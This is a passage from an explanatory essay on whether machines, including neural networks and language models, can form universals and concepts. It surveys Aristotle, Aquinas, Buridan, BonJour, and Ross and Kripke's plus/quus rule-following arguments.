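# Whether machines can form universals and concepts, and what would count as evidence

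## What are universals, concepts and abstraction?

A universal is something that many particular things can share, as all triangles share triangularity and all ripe tomatoes share redness. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether universals exist, and about how people come to think of them when they see and touch only particular things. Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples, now sort pictures and use words in ways that look like general thought, so the question of how people come to think of universals now extends to machines.

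### One triangle and all triangles

A teacher draws a triangle in chalk on the left half of a blackboard. Its longest side is 30 centimetres, and it can be wiped away. The teacher uses it to prove Thales' theorem, that any triangle inscribed in a semicircle has a right angle. *The Medieval Problem of Universals* (2000), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces its subject with the same proof. The ends of the diameter are A and B, the third corner of the triangle is D, and the centre of the circle is C. The lines CA, CB and CD are all radii, so triangles ACD and DCB each have two equal sides and therefore two equal angles. The angle at D therefore equals the sum of the angles at A and B. All three angles add up to 180 degrees, so the angle at D is 90 degrees.

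The proof does not depend on the 30 centimetres. The theorem covers infinitely many triangles, but the class has looked at only one, and that one fits badly because, under a magnifying glass, the chalk lines are ragged and the radii unequal. The pupils have understood something about triangles in general, which have no length in centimetres and no position on the board.

The drawn triangle is a *particular*, a single thing that can be in only one place at a time. Triangularity is a *universal*. Universals are usually distinguished from particulars by being repeatable, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universals*. Philosophers have not agreed on anything more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in Metaphysics* lists six proposed marks of a universal, including being true of many things and being wholly present in several places at once, and finds no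 consensus on any of them.

A *concept* is what a thinker uses to think of a kind, property or relation in general. Philosophers have not settled what sort of thing a concept is, and *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out three main answers. A concept may be a mental representation, something like a word in the head. It may be an ability, such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about cats. Or it may be an abstract object, a meaning that different people can grasp. Frege complained in 1892 that people use the word sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical one, and sometimes in a confused mixture of both, a remark quoted at the start of *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007).

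*Abstraction* means reaching something general from particulars by leaving out what differs between them. This raises a puzzle. Every triangle is either isosceles, with at least two equal sides, or scalene, with none. A universal triangle would have to be one or the other because it is a triangle, but also neither because it must stand for both sorts. Boethius, writing in the early sixth century, answered that we can think of a triangle without thinking about whether it is isosceles or scalene. This involves no error, whereas thinking that the triangle is neither would be false. Locke and Berkeley later disagreed about what such a general idea could be like.

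### Where the universal is, and what forming one would mean

Platonic realists hold that triangularity exists outside space and time, apart from every triangle and every mind, and that drawn figures are triangles by participating in it. On this view, nobody forms a universal. A thinker could at most come into contact with one that already exists. That contact is hard to explain for both brains and chips, since a thing outside space and time cannot affect either.

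Moderate realists, who follow Aristotle, hold that the universal exists in the triangles themselves. The chalk figure and a road sign really have something in common, and it exists only in such things. On this view, forming a universal means separating in thought a feature that never occurs separately in the world. According to Pasnau's *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas*, Aquinas held that the intellect conceives the natures of material objects universally by abstracting them.

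Conceptualists hold that generality exists only in minds. Outside the mind there are individual triangles, united by the one concept that covers them all. On this view, forming a universal is the same as forming a concept.

Nominalists about universals hold that only particulars exist. They say the chalk figure and the road sign are both triangles because the word "triangle" is true of both, or because they resemble each other, and that no further entity explains the likeness. Some nominalists admit *tropes*, which are particular qualities, so the sign and the chalk figure each have their own triangular shape. Strictly, nobody forms a universal on the nominalist view either. A person or a machine could instead acquire a general sign, which is a word or other mark that applies to many things.

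These labels simplify the history. Medieval authors on every side denied that Plato's Forms exist as independent eternal entities, and they agreed that things have features which a mind can think of in a universal way. They disagreed about how the features, the concepts and the words are related.

The positions in the list are about what exists, not about who or what can think, so Plato's need not be the hardest for a machine to satisfy and the others easier. A nominalist may still hold that only a conscious being uses a sign with understanding, and Platonism alone gives no reason to think that brains have a contact with the Forms that silicon lacks. The choice of position affects how we would describe a machine's success more than how likely that success is.

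### Content and vehicle

When a pupil thinks about triangles in general, the thinking is a particular event that happens at one time, in one head, and presumably involves certain cells in one brain. But what the thought is about has no size or place. Philosophers call the state that carries a thought its *vehicle* and what the thought is about its *content*. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares concepts to words on a page, which are physical things that carry meaning. The printed word "triangle" is perhaps a centimetre long and does not have three sides, yet it stands for triangles of any size.

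This old distinction appears in Aquinas's *On Being and Essence* (1997 translation), which argues that the form of human nature in a person's intellect is itself a particular thing, and is universal only because it is equally a likeness of all human beings. Aquinas compared it to a statue that is one piece of matter but represents many men. He was arguing against Averroes, who had inferred from the universality of what people understand that they must all share a single intellect. That inference treats the universality of the content as a property of the vehicle.

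One quick argument against machines is that their states are all particular and physical, so none of them can be about anything general. This makes the same mistake in the other direction, since by that reasoning no printed word could be general either. There are better arguments that the intellect is immaterial, as Aquinas himself believed. The distinction also doesn't show that a machine's states do have general content. The word "triangle" has its meaning because people use it that way, and the statue portrays many men because its sculptor and viewers take it to. Whether a state inside a machine could be about all triangles without anyone outside giving it that content is a separate and harder question.

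### Three questions in one

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that researchers use words such as "understanding" in different senses and so risk talking past one another. "Can a machine form universals?" invites the same trouble, because it can mean at least three things:

- **Grasp.** Can a machine grasp a universal as philosophers have said an intellect does, knowing what a triangle is in such a way as to see why the theorem must hold of every one?
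- **Concept.** Can a machine have the concept of a triangle, by whatever standard people ought to meet for having it?
- **General state.** Can a machine have an internal state that stands for triangles as a kind, and that the machine uses as standing for them?

The theories of representation that Millière and Buckner survey offer workable conditions for a general state, such as one that represents triangles. The state must carry information about triangles, meaning that triangles reliably cause it. It must also guide what the system does next in a way suited to triangles, so that altering the state alters the behaviour to match. Finally, it must be able to misrepresent, which requires something it is supposed to track. Either a history of learning or a designer's intention may determine what that is.

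A very simple machine can meet all of this. Suppose a factory sorts plastic tiles with a camera and a circuit, and one wire in the circuit carries a high voltage whenever a triangular tile goes by, whatever its size or color. The voltage opens a gate, and the tile drops into the right bin. If someone cuts the wire, the triangles go past the bin. The engineers installed the wire to detect triangles, so the machine makes a mistake when a chipped square triggers the voltage.

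Few people would say the sorter has the concept of a triangle, because it cannot wonder whether something is a triangle, deny that squares are triangles, or work out that cutting a triangle from one corner to the opposite side makes two triangles. Human hearing shows the same gap between responding to a category and having a concept of it. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry points out that hearing an /r/ does not require a representation of /r/ that the hearer could use in deliberate thinking. The sorter is even further from grasping a universal, since nothing about the wire bears on why Thales' theorem is true. So the sorter has a general state, but this leaves open whether any machine could have a concept or grasp a universal.

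The separation also holds in the other direction. In an example from Daniel Dennett, reported by Margolis and Laurence, it may make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. If concepts are abilities, a machine might have one without any single internal state that stands for the kind. A researcher who looked for such a state and found none would not have shown that the concept was missing.

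### What a neural network is

The machines now in dispute are mostly *neural networks*, which consist of simple units arranged in *layers* and called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. They come in a fixed order, so they form a *vector*, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space.

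Imagine a network that looks at drawings and has a layer of only three neurons. The next layer contains a neuron with weights of 2, −2 and 0 for those three activations. With invented figures:

| Drawing | Activations | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small triangle | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Large triangle | (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Small square | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | −1.6 | 0 |

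The third activation rises with the size of the drawing, and the neuron in the next layer gives it a weight of zero. In a limited, arithmetical sense, that neuron leaves out something that differs between triangles and keeps something they share. Each row of activations is also a vehicle, three numbers in one computer at one moment. The table does not determine the content of those activations. If every triangle the network had processed stood on its base, an activation that tracked pointed tops would have given the same three rows. Real layers hold far more than three numbers, and a property often corresponds to a pattern across many of them, which makes it harder to tell what any pattern tracks.

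*Training* sets the network's weights, so no programmer writes them in by hand. The network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how far the output fell short, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Over millions or billions of examples, the network becomes good at the task.

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it gives "be" a high probability. To write, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The usual design, the transformer, gives each token a vector and revises that vector layer by layer based on the other tokens, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect what "it" refers to in that sentence. To make a chatbot, developers train the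 model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, a stage called *post-training*.

### What the training goal leaves open

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a language model cannot have concepts because it only predicts the next word. They say people who make this argument overlook post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

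Two models can both be trained to predict the next word and still learn different things. Suppose the training text contains many lines of the form "A triangle has angles of 50 and 60 degrees, so the third is 70." One model might store each pair of angles with its answer, while another might learn to subtract both angles from 180. Both will make the same predictions on those lines and have the same loss. But if angles of 37 and 81 degrees never occurred together in training, the model that subtracts will answer 62, and the other will have no stored answer.

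The example also shows that an enthusiast can't conclude from a run of correct answers that the model has the rule. Millière and Buckner do rule out the crudest sceptical view, that language models are giant look-up tables. Models reproduce some training passages word for word, but they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. A more careful sceptic says that models do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases less like them. There is evidence for this, since a trivial change of wording can make a model fail at a task it had seemed able to do. To settle such a case, researchers have to study the trained model itself, either by running well-controlled tests of its behaviour or by changing its activations during a run.

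Facts about a network before training are still relevant to what it can do and represent. Mathematicians can prove that transformers under given constraints cannot solve certain problems. The training goal may also affect what a model's states represent, even where it is a poor guide to the model's abilities. Some theories hold that what a state represents depends on what learning selected it for. On these theories, next-word prediction should favor states that track grammar, because a model that loses track of a plural subject will get the verb wrong. Millière and Buckner think next-word prediction seems much less suited to producing states whose function is to track things outside language, such as triangles, and they point to an argument that post-training could produce them.

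## Does thinking of a universal require an immaterial intellect?

The oldest argument that no machine can grasp a universal comes from Aristotle and, after him, Thomas Aquinas. They argued that nothing bodily can grasp one, though they had living organs in mind. If they were right, a computer fails for the same reason that brain tissue alone would fail, and no improvement in its design will help. A machine might still fail if they were wrong, but for some reason other than being material.

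### Aristotle's mind without an organ

In *On the Soul*, book 3, chapter 4, Aristotle argues that the mind has no bodily nature of its own. Sight perceives colours and hearing perceives sounds, but a person can think about anything. He reasons that a bodily nature would interfere with this, much as a tinted lens distorts the colours seen through it. He adds that a dazzling light leaves the eye unable to see dim things, whereas someone who has just thought about something highly intelligible is better able to think about less intelligible things.

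Neither point is very convincing now. Mathematicians get tired, and a computer made of silicon can store a treatise on silicon. But Aristotle also distinguishes perceiving flesh from thinking of what it is to be flesh, and Aquinas used that distinction to make an argument that has held up better.

### Aquinas from the apple to the concept

Aquinas thought all human knowledge of material things begins in the senses. Cory (2018), in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, illustrates the process with an apple. Its colour, texture and smell act on the sense organs, and these effects pass inward until they produce a *phantasm*, a likeness of this particular apple in the imagination. A phantasm is a state of the brain, and Aquinas held that nothing bodily can act on something immaterial by its own power. A power of the soul, the *agent intellect*, therefore works with the phantasm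 to produce the *intelligible species*, an immaterial likeness of what an apple is. Once the *possible intellect* has received this likeness, the person can think of apples in general.

The two intellects come from Aristotle's next chapter, where he describes a mind that becomes all things and a mind that produces all things. *Aquinas's Abstractionism* (Smit, 2002) explains that some of Aristotle's Arabic commentators took one or both to be a single intellect outside individual people. Aquinas held that each human soul has both.

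Question 85 in the first part of Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, discusses what the species leaves out. Like Boethius with the triangle, Aquinas holds that leaving something out of a thought does not mean denying it. The thought of a human being leaves out this flesh and these bones but keeps flesh and bones in general, because they are part of what a human being is. The content of a universal thought can therefore include matter, so Aquinas cannot be arguing simply that we think about immaterial things.

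On Cory's reading of Aquinas, particularity is lost as a side effect when a material thing causes an immaterial likeness. She warns against picturing the agent intellect as comparing many apples and deleting the differences. If she is right, Aquinas did not hold the view that Peter Geach later attacked, that people form concepts by picking out a feature common to several experiences.

Aquinas gives the argument for immateriality in an earlier article of the same work, *Whether the soul is composed of matter and form?* A thing's *form*, in this vocabulary, is what makes it the kind of thing it is. His reasoning runs as follows:

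1. A knower knows a thing by having that thing's form in it.
2. Whatever takes in a form takes it in according to its own condition.
3. Matter makes forms individual, so a form in matter is the form of this one thing.
4. A knower that took in forms through a bodily organ would therefore know only individuals, as the senses do.
5. The human intellect knows natures universally. It knows, for instance, what a stone is, and not only this stone.
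6. The human intellect therefore takes in forms without matter, and contains no matter itself.

Most modern readers will balk at the opening premise, which Aquinas means quite literally. He holds that an intellect must become "treeish", in Cory's phrase, to know trees. Someone who explains representation by causes and uses will say that a state can stand for trees without resembling one. The factory sorter's wire stood for triangular tiles and had only a voltage in common with them. A defender of the argument can drop the talk of forms and say only that a knower represents what it knows. The argument then depends almost entirely on step 4, the claim that a bodily state can represent only individuals.

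### What a dog has and lacks

Many recent critics of materialism start from consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to smell a rose, or from aboutness, meaning that mental states are directed at things. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, explains why the Aristotelian tradition starts from neither. Descartes and his contemporaries described matter as colourless particles with no purposes, so they placed directedness and colours as we experience them in the mind. Aristotelians never accepted that description of matter. They hold that a dog feels pain and that its desire for food is directed at the food, and they count both as states of the dog's body. Feser is willing to attribute directedness even to inanimate matter, such as the phosphorus in a match head, which he says points toward flame.

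On this view, the dog lacks concepts, and so it cannot join them into judgments or reason from one judgment to another. Proof that a computer felt something, or that its states were about things in the world, would therefore only put it on a level with the dog. A Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, could accept the proof and still deny that the computer had an intellect.

Writers in this tradition compare concepts with mental images to argue that a concept is more than anything the senses supply. A mental image of a circle shows one of a particular size, while the concept covers circles of every size. Descartes's example was the chiliagon, a figure with 1,000 sides. Nobody can form a mental image of it that differs from an image of a circle or of a figure with 1,002 sides. Yet a pupil can tell the 1,000-sided and 1,002-sided figures apart in thought, by working out that their angles add up to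 179,640 and 180,000 degrees respectively.

This is good evidence that concepts are not mental pictures. To rule out machines, the argument would have to cover every physical state, and Feser tries to extend it. If the neurons active during a thought about circles happened to form a circle, he says, that would be one more particular circle, imperfect and with its own size and place. He also argues that if the brain's symbols are not pictures, nothing in their own nature connects them with circles, and that causes can't supply the connection. In an example he borrows from John Haldane, triangles and trilaterals are the same things, because whatever has three angles has three sides and vice versa. They therefore have the same effects on us, but *triangle* and *trilateral* are different concepts.

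Haldane's example shows that the cause of a state alone does not settle its content, but it leaves open whether other physical facts could help. One program might classify figures by counting corners and another by counting sides. They would respond to the same figures but go through different steps, and they would make different mistakes on a figure with one side rubbed out. A materialist can say that the two concepts likewise differ in what a thinker does with them.

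Neural activations are hard to classify as either images or concepts. If a network gives a figure's size a weight of zero, its later states carry no information about size, so they are not pictures of a triangle of some size. Paul Churchland's *Plato's Camera* (2012) went further and claimed that the brain captures abstract universals through patterns of activation. Feser objects that Churchland is no longer talking about concepts, because concepts make up judgments, which are true or false, and Churchland himself denies that the ordinary notion of truth applies to such patterns. The objection is fair against calling a pattern a concept merely because it groups similar things together. It is weaker when a system uses its patterns to produce statements that are true or false and follow from one another.

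### Is a universal thought universal in the same way?

In 1998 Robert Pasnau charged Aquinas with a "content fallacy", which is confusing what a thought is about with the thought itself. A thought about a red sports car, for example, is not itself red. Aquinas had opposed the same confusion in Averroes. In *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, O'Callaghan names Joseph Novak as another critic who makes the charge.

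Feser replies that a more charitable reading removes the fallacy. On his reading, the objects of thought have a property which entails that they are immaterial. Thought has the same property, so thought is immaterial too. For Aquinas the property is universality. The universal *circle* applies to every circle without exception, and so does a geometer's thought about circles. (Feser's main interest is a version by James Ross with determinacy as the property, on which no physical process ever follows one definite rule.)

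The reasoning is valid only if "universal" means the same thing throughout, which is doubtful. Circularity applies to coins and wheels because each of them is circular, whereas the geometer's thought applies to them because it is about them. If "universal" means having many instances, the thought is not universal, because coins and wheels are not instances of it. If it means being about many things, the thought is universal, but so is the printed word "circle", which is ink. Feser would answer that ink has no meaning of its own and could have stood for anything. That may be right, but it is a different argument, about where meaning comes from, and it does not depend on universality.

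Medieval philosophers knew of the two senses. In a passage quoted in *Indifference vs. Universality of Mental Representation in Ockham, Buridan, and Aquinas* (Klima 2011), William of Ockham calls a concept singular in itself and universal because we can predicate it of many things. Aquinas made much the same point with his comparison to a statue. He adds, in *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, that the human nature we understand exists only in individual human beings. His account therefore lacks the separate, immaterial object that Feser's reconstruction needs as the source of thought's character.

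Aquinas's own argument is stronger than the reconstruction. He infers what the intellect must be like from how it knows, using the premise that anything received in matter represents only an individual. Klima (2016), in *From Semantics to the Philosophy of Mind*, likewise maintains that Aquinas need not commit the content fallacy. A critic should therefore attack this premise about matter.

### Buridan's horse

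In the fourteenth century, John Buridan accepted the immateriality of the human intellect as a matter of faith, but denied that our ability to think of universals proved it. He pointed out that a horse's hunger and thirst are bodily appetites, yet a thirsty horse doesn't want any particular water and will drink whichever water it comes to first. So a material power can be directed at its object in a general way.

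Klima (2022), in *Aquinas vs. Buridan on the Universality of Human Concepts*, replies that Buridan confuses two kinds of generality. A representation may fit many things merely because it fails to tell them apart. A blurred photograph of one man can pass for a photograph of his brother, though it still depicts only the one man. A universal concept, by contrast, represents what many things have in common and leaves out their individuality. The horse's thirst is general only in the way the photograph is. Klima also argues that Buridan's own account of representation commits him to the conclusion he rejected.

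The distinction is real, and Hilary Putnam's example of a dog supports it, though Feser uses the example for another purpose. A dog is as content with a vegetable substitute that looks, smells and tastes like meat as with meat. Nothing in the dog determines whether its inner state represents meat or anything with that taste, so the state doesn't seem specific enough to count as a concept of meat.

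But to defend Aquinas, Klima must explain why matter can produce only blurred representations, as well as how these differ from universal concepts. A thinker shows that they have a universal concept by rejecting the blurred substitute on learning what it is, or by seeing that Thales' theorem holds for triangles that look nothing like the one on the board. Buridan's opponent has not shown that no arrangement of matter could do these things. Aquinas's own reason is that matter makes forms individual. This establishes that a material state *is* one individual thing, but not that it is *about* only one individual thing. The intelligible species is also one individual thing, yet Aquinas holds that it represents something universal.

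### BonJour on symbols

Laurence BonJour reached a related conclusion without appealing to Aristotle's forms or matter. His *Is Thought a Symbolic Process?* (1991) examines the view that thinking is having symbols in the head, which get their content from their relations to each other or to the world. Suppose someone's thought about triangles consists in having a symbol, T. Nothing in T itself makes it about triangles, since a different mark could have served the same purpose. T's relations to other symbols don't determine what it is about either, because one pattern of relations can fit several subjects. In plane projective geometry, for example, exchanging "point" and "line" throughout turns every theorem into another theorem.

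The symbol T's causal relations to actual triangles might settle what T is about. But those relations lie outside the thinker, who has only T and the other symbols to go on and so could not tell, from within, what the thought was about. BonJour holds that we plainly do know what we are thinking about, and concludes that thought is not fundamentally symbolic. He later suggested, acknowledging Aquinas, that the universal itself is somehow a constituent of the thought.

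Feser makes a similar point using a Scholastic distinction. Smoke, a barber's pole and a written word are signs, but they are also things in their own right. A concept, on this account, is only a sign, so it cannot be separated from its meaning. The argument for such signs is that if every sign needed another to give its meaning, the explanations would never end.

One reply to BonJour comes from Tyler Burge's work on self-knowledge. When people think "I am thinking that triangles have three sides", the thought about triangles is part of the thought about themselves. Whatever gives the first thought its content gives the second the same content, so people cannot be wrong about what they are thinking. They don't need to inspect a symbol and work out its meaning, or know how their symbols came to have meaning. The reply shows how a symbol-user could report its thoughts correctly. BonJour can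 answer that it leaves out understanding them, since a system that understood nothing could report its thoughts correctly in the same way. The two sides then disagree about whether understanding is anything more than using symbols correctly, and BonJour's argument does not settle that.

BonJour's conclusion counts against a computer that works only by symbols, and equally against any theory that the brain works that way. But it also does not show that thinking requires a soul, because it does not rule out a physical thing whose states have content in some other way.

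### Language models and the sensory soul

Philosophers in the Thomist tradition have often taken predication, which is saying that a particular thing has some general feature, as evidence of an intellect, because no animal other than humans seems to do it. Language models also fluently write sentences such as "This figure is a triangle", so a Thomist must either credit them with an immaterial intellect or explain why their sentences are not evidence of one.

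One explanation is that the model has never abstracted anything from things outside language and only arranges words as people have arranged them. This was a natural explanation for models trained only on text, but it fits less well for a model that also learns from photographs, because photographs at least record particular things.

Klima argues that any computer processes information in a material medium, so if Aquinas is right, its information can be universal only in a secondary sense, derived from the concepts of the people who made and use it. A model's sentences would be general in the way a printed page is. This explanation does not depend on the training data. In his lecture *What Can We Learn from Aquinas About AI?* (2025), Klima adds that even artificial general intelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence, though it could be a powerful tool for human understanding.

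Aquinas's psychology can also accommodate machine learning below the level of the intellect. He grants animals an estimative power, by which a sheep recognises a wolf as dangerous although danger is not a colour or a smell. In people he calls the corresponding power "particular reason", because it compares individual cases, and he assigns it to an organ in the middle of the head. A Thomist can put pattern recognition at this level. A network that learned from a million pictures to sort triangles from squares would then be doing well what Aquinas already thought a body could do. This is a substantial concession, since much of what people call intelligence in daily life consists in comparing cases.

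In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) allows that someone might credit a machine with what Aquinas calls knowledge, which is drawing correct conclusions from sound premises. But he doubts that a machine could have the understanding this knowledge rests on, a direct grasp of first principles.

### Would anyone notice the difference?

Klima draws his conclusion from what computers are made of, so no performance could count against it. If universality in a machine is always borrowed, then a model's universality is borrowed whether or not it proves a new theorem.

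Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, leans towards an Augustinian dualism of soul and body rather than towards Aquinas, but he too argues that only something immaterial could have certain powers of reason. His argument is more open to refutation because he names signs that these powers are absent. One concerns *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A logic student who has seen why the rule is valid will keep to it through months of bad arguments. A language model, he says, will give it up if retrained on enough fallacies, and he concludes that it never saw why the rule was valid.

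The two cases differ because retraining changes the model's weights directly, whereas the student only reads. The human counterpart of retraining would be an intervention in the student's brain, and Aquinas himself observed that an injury to a bodily organ can stop people from understanding what they knew before. A fairer test would leave the weights alone, put the fallacies in the text that the model reads, and check whether it still rejected them. A model might fail this test, but its failure would not show that every material system must fail.

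Another of Menuge's signs is the infinite loop. A colleague's index sends readers from "infinite loop" to "vicious circle" and back again. People notice the loop and stop, while a looping program runs until something outside it intervenes. But a language model that receives the two entries as text, like a human reader, does not have to execute them and can answer that they refer to each other. Menuge considers adding a program that watches for loops, but holds that real recognition of a loop seems to require self-consciousness. This shifts his argument from concepts to consciousness, which the Aristotelians had deliberately left out of their case.

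Evidence from the brain does not distinguish the views either. Aquinas held that the intellect cannot think in this life without turning to phantasms, which are bodily. He would therefore expect, as a materialist does, that every thought of a universal comes with brain activity and that brain damage disrupts such thought. They disagree about whether that activity is enough for the thought, and brain scans cannot rule out that something immaterial is also involved.

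## Can a physical machine follow one definite rule?

Aquinas argued from the universality of thought, while James Ross, an American philosopher in the same tradition, argued from its exactness. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), Ross argued that some of our thinking follows exactly one rule and no physical process ever does, so that kind of thinking cannot be wholly physical.

Ross calls a process "determinate" when it realises one rule and excludes every incompatible rule. This is different from causal determinism. A machine could be perfectly predictable and still be indeterminate in Ross's sense if nothing about it settled which rule it was following.

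### Adding, as Ross understands it

Ross argues that someone who really adds 11 and 11 to get 22 is doing something that would also give 44 for 22 and 22, and the right sum for any other pair, including numbers too long to write down. He says the whole rule has to be present in that single act. He makes the same claim about *modus ponens*, the rule that infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. It is valid because no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion, so reasoning that was indeterminate between this form and an unreliable one would not be valid.

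Ross also distinguishes a rule from the list of answers it gives. He imagines a device that fetches each answer from an address, in a sealed envelope, and hands it over unopened. Even if its answers always matched those of addition, the device would not be adding. He also distinguishes adding from guessing, estimating and, more surprisingly, following a routine or algorithm. Adding, in his sense, is a kind of understanding.

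### Plus and quus

Ross borrows an example from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) to argue that physical processes are indeterminate. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

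| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past answers fit both plus and quus. If you meant quus, the answer that accords with your past usage is 5, and you have just made a mistake. You may remember telling yourself "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic can ask what you meant by those words too. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has some number larger than any they have ever added. Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about what you meant, not merely that you cannot find it out.

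Anyone can test a calculator on 68 and 57, so Ross uses functions that differ from addition only where no one can test the calculator. One of them gives the ordinary sum for the next 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that, so two plus two would make 5 only long after the calculator had crumbled. Even a machine that ran forever would not escape the problem, because no machine can do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead. It might add infinitely many pairs of even numbers correctly, for example, while addition and a rival function differed only on odd ones.

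Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the machine computes, whereas Ross concludes that it computes none of the candidate functions. He argues that anything that really added would rule out every function incompatible with addition. The machine rules out none of them, so it never adds. It only simulates adding, "the way puppets walk". Ross compares it to a flight simulator, which really trains pilots even though they aren't flying.

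Feser, who defends Ross, presents a milder view that a pocket calculator does add, but only because its designers and users intend it to. Oerter (2013), in *What Does Ross Say?*, quotes Ross's statement that the machine never adds and finds no such allowance in it. Oerter is right about the 1992 article. The milder view is easier to believe, but it has an odd consequence for neural networks. An engineer designs a calculator's circuits to add, but nobody writes a rule for addition into a language model, because training sets its weights. If a machine's rule comes from its designers' intentions, those intentions do much less to determine a trained model's rule than a calculator's.

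### Dispositions, limits and faults

The obvious reply is that the rule depends on what the machine *would* do as well as on what it has done. A new calculator has never received 68 and 57 as inputs, but its makers have built it so that it would display 125 if it did. This disposition is a physical fact, and it seems to favour plus as the rule.

A real machine's dispositions cover only a limited range of cases, which makes it difficult to say which rule it follows. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error when someone enters 99,999,999 + 1. Taken literally, its dispositions fit a function that gives sums of up to eight digits and an error message for anything larger. With a bigger display and more memory it could go on adding, but there are many ways of enlarging a calculator, and to pick the one that goes on adding we have to assume that addition was its rule.

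Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, makes this point with a simpler device that the computer scientist Edward Stabler proposed in an argument against Kripke. A wire carries electrical pulses, so that three pulses in give three pulses out. Stabler said that the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most 10 pulses and outputs nothing if more go in. We can call this wire a limited device for identity or, equally, an excellent device for "quidentity", which returns numbers up to 10 unchanged and gives 0 for larger ones. We can use physics to explain why an eleventh pulse stops the output, but not to decide whether the wire has failed.

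Mistakes cause similar trouble within the limits. A pupil who forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. We want to say that the pupil is adding badly, but the pupil's dispositions perfectly fit a different function, one that drops carries. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, develops this objection from Kripke and adds one of his own. He argues that you are disposed to answer 125 *because* you mean plus, so meaning plus cannot be that disposition, since a disposition cannot explain itself. This argument is plausible for a person but has less force for a calculator, because the circuit already explains the disposition without reference to what the calculator means.

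A defender of dispositions can fall back on the smaller claim that the calculator determinately computes sums of numbers up to eight digits. Addition and its rivals give the same answers over that range, so the claim doesn't depend on which of them the calculator follows. The restricted rule is enough for doing accounts, but addition covers every pair of numbers, so a machine with only that rule would not be adding in the sense that Ross says people do.

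### Opening the machine

Ross's examples concern inputs and outputs, and the blog post *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013) objects that he treats the calculator as a black box. If we opened it, we would find circuits that add one column at a time and carry, but no clock counting off 10⁴⁰ years or component that compares each number with 57. A machine that computed quus would need such a part.

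Ross anticipates the objection and says that the indeterminacy remains in however much detail we describe the mechanism. On one reading this is false. A complete description of the calculator, together with the laws of physics, fixes what it would display for any input, at least if we ignore quantum chance. If a transistor is going to burn out next year, a full enough description will include whatever will cause that. So if two calculators have the same physical make-up, one cannot have a hidden tendency to change its behaviour in the distant future that the other lacks.

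Feser's answer concerns what counts as a fault. Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, held that physical things can be determinate, and by Feser's account his example was the logic gate. An and-gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while an or-gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. Feser replies, following Kripke, that nobody can tell from the physics whether a circuit is an and-gate or a broken gate of another kind. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 may be a working and-gate, or an or-gate that fails whenever its inputs differ. The electrons behave the same way on either description, and in Feser's view only the designer's purpose makes one of them right.

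Dillard later offered a comparison with cell division, which Feser (2017) discusses in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*. In mitosis a cell passes on an exact copy of its chromosomes. Dillard's imaginary "schmitosis" matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, yet we don't conclude that there is no fact about which process the cell is undergoing, or that something immaterial is involved. Feser grants this for the sake of argument but replies that Ross's argument is about meaning, which mitosis doesn't have.

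That reply is a significant concession. If a cell can really be undergoing mitosis, then a rival description that fits the same cases, as quus does, is not enough to make a physical process indeterminate. Ross's case then depends on whether anything physical can make 125 the *right* answer and 5 a mistake. But cell division seems to have a standard of correctness even though nobody designed the cell, since a division that leaves one cell with an extra chromosome has gone wrong.

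### Surroundings, history and natural likeness

According to Feser, Brian Leftow suggested that a brain and its physical environment might together fix a standard of correctness that the brain alone cannot. Feser first replies with W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and Quine argued that the speaker's behaviour and surroundings fit all three. Feser's second reply treats the person and the rest of the universe as one enormous adding machine. He says that nothing in that machine determines whether the person's next answer is a sum or a malfunction in a system that computes quus.

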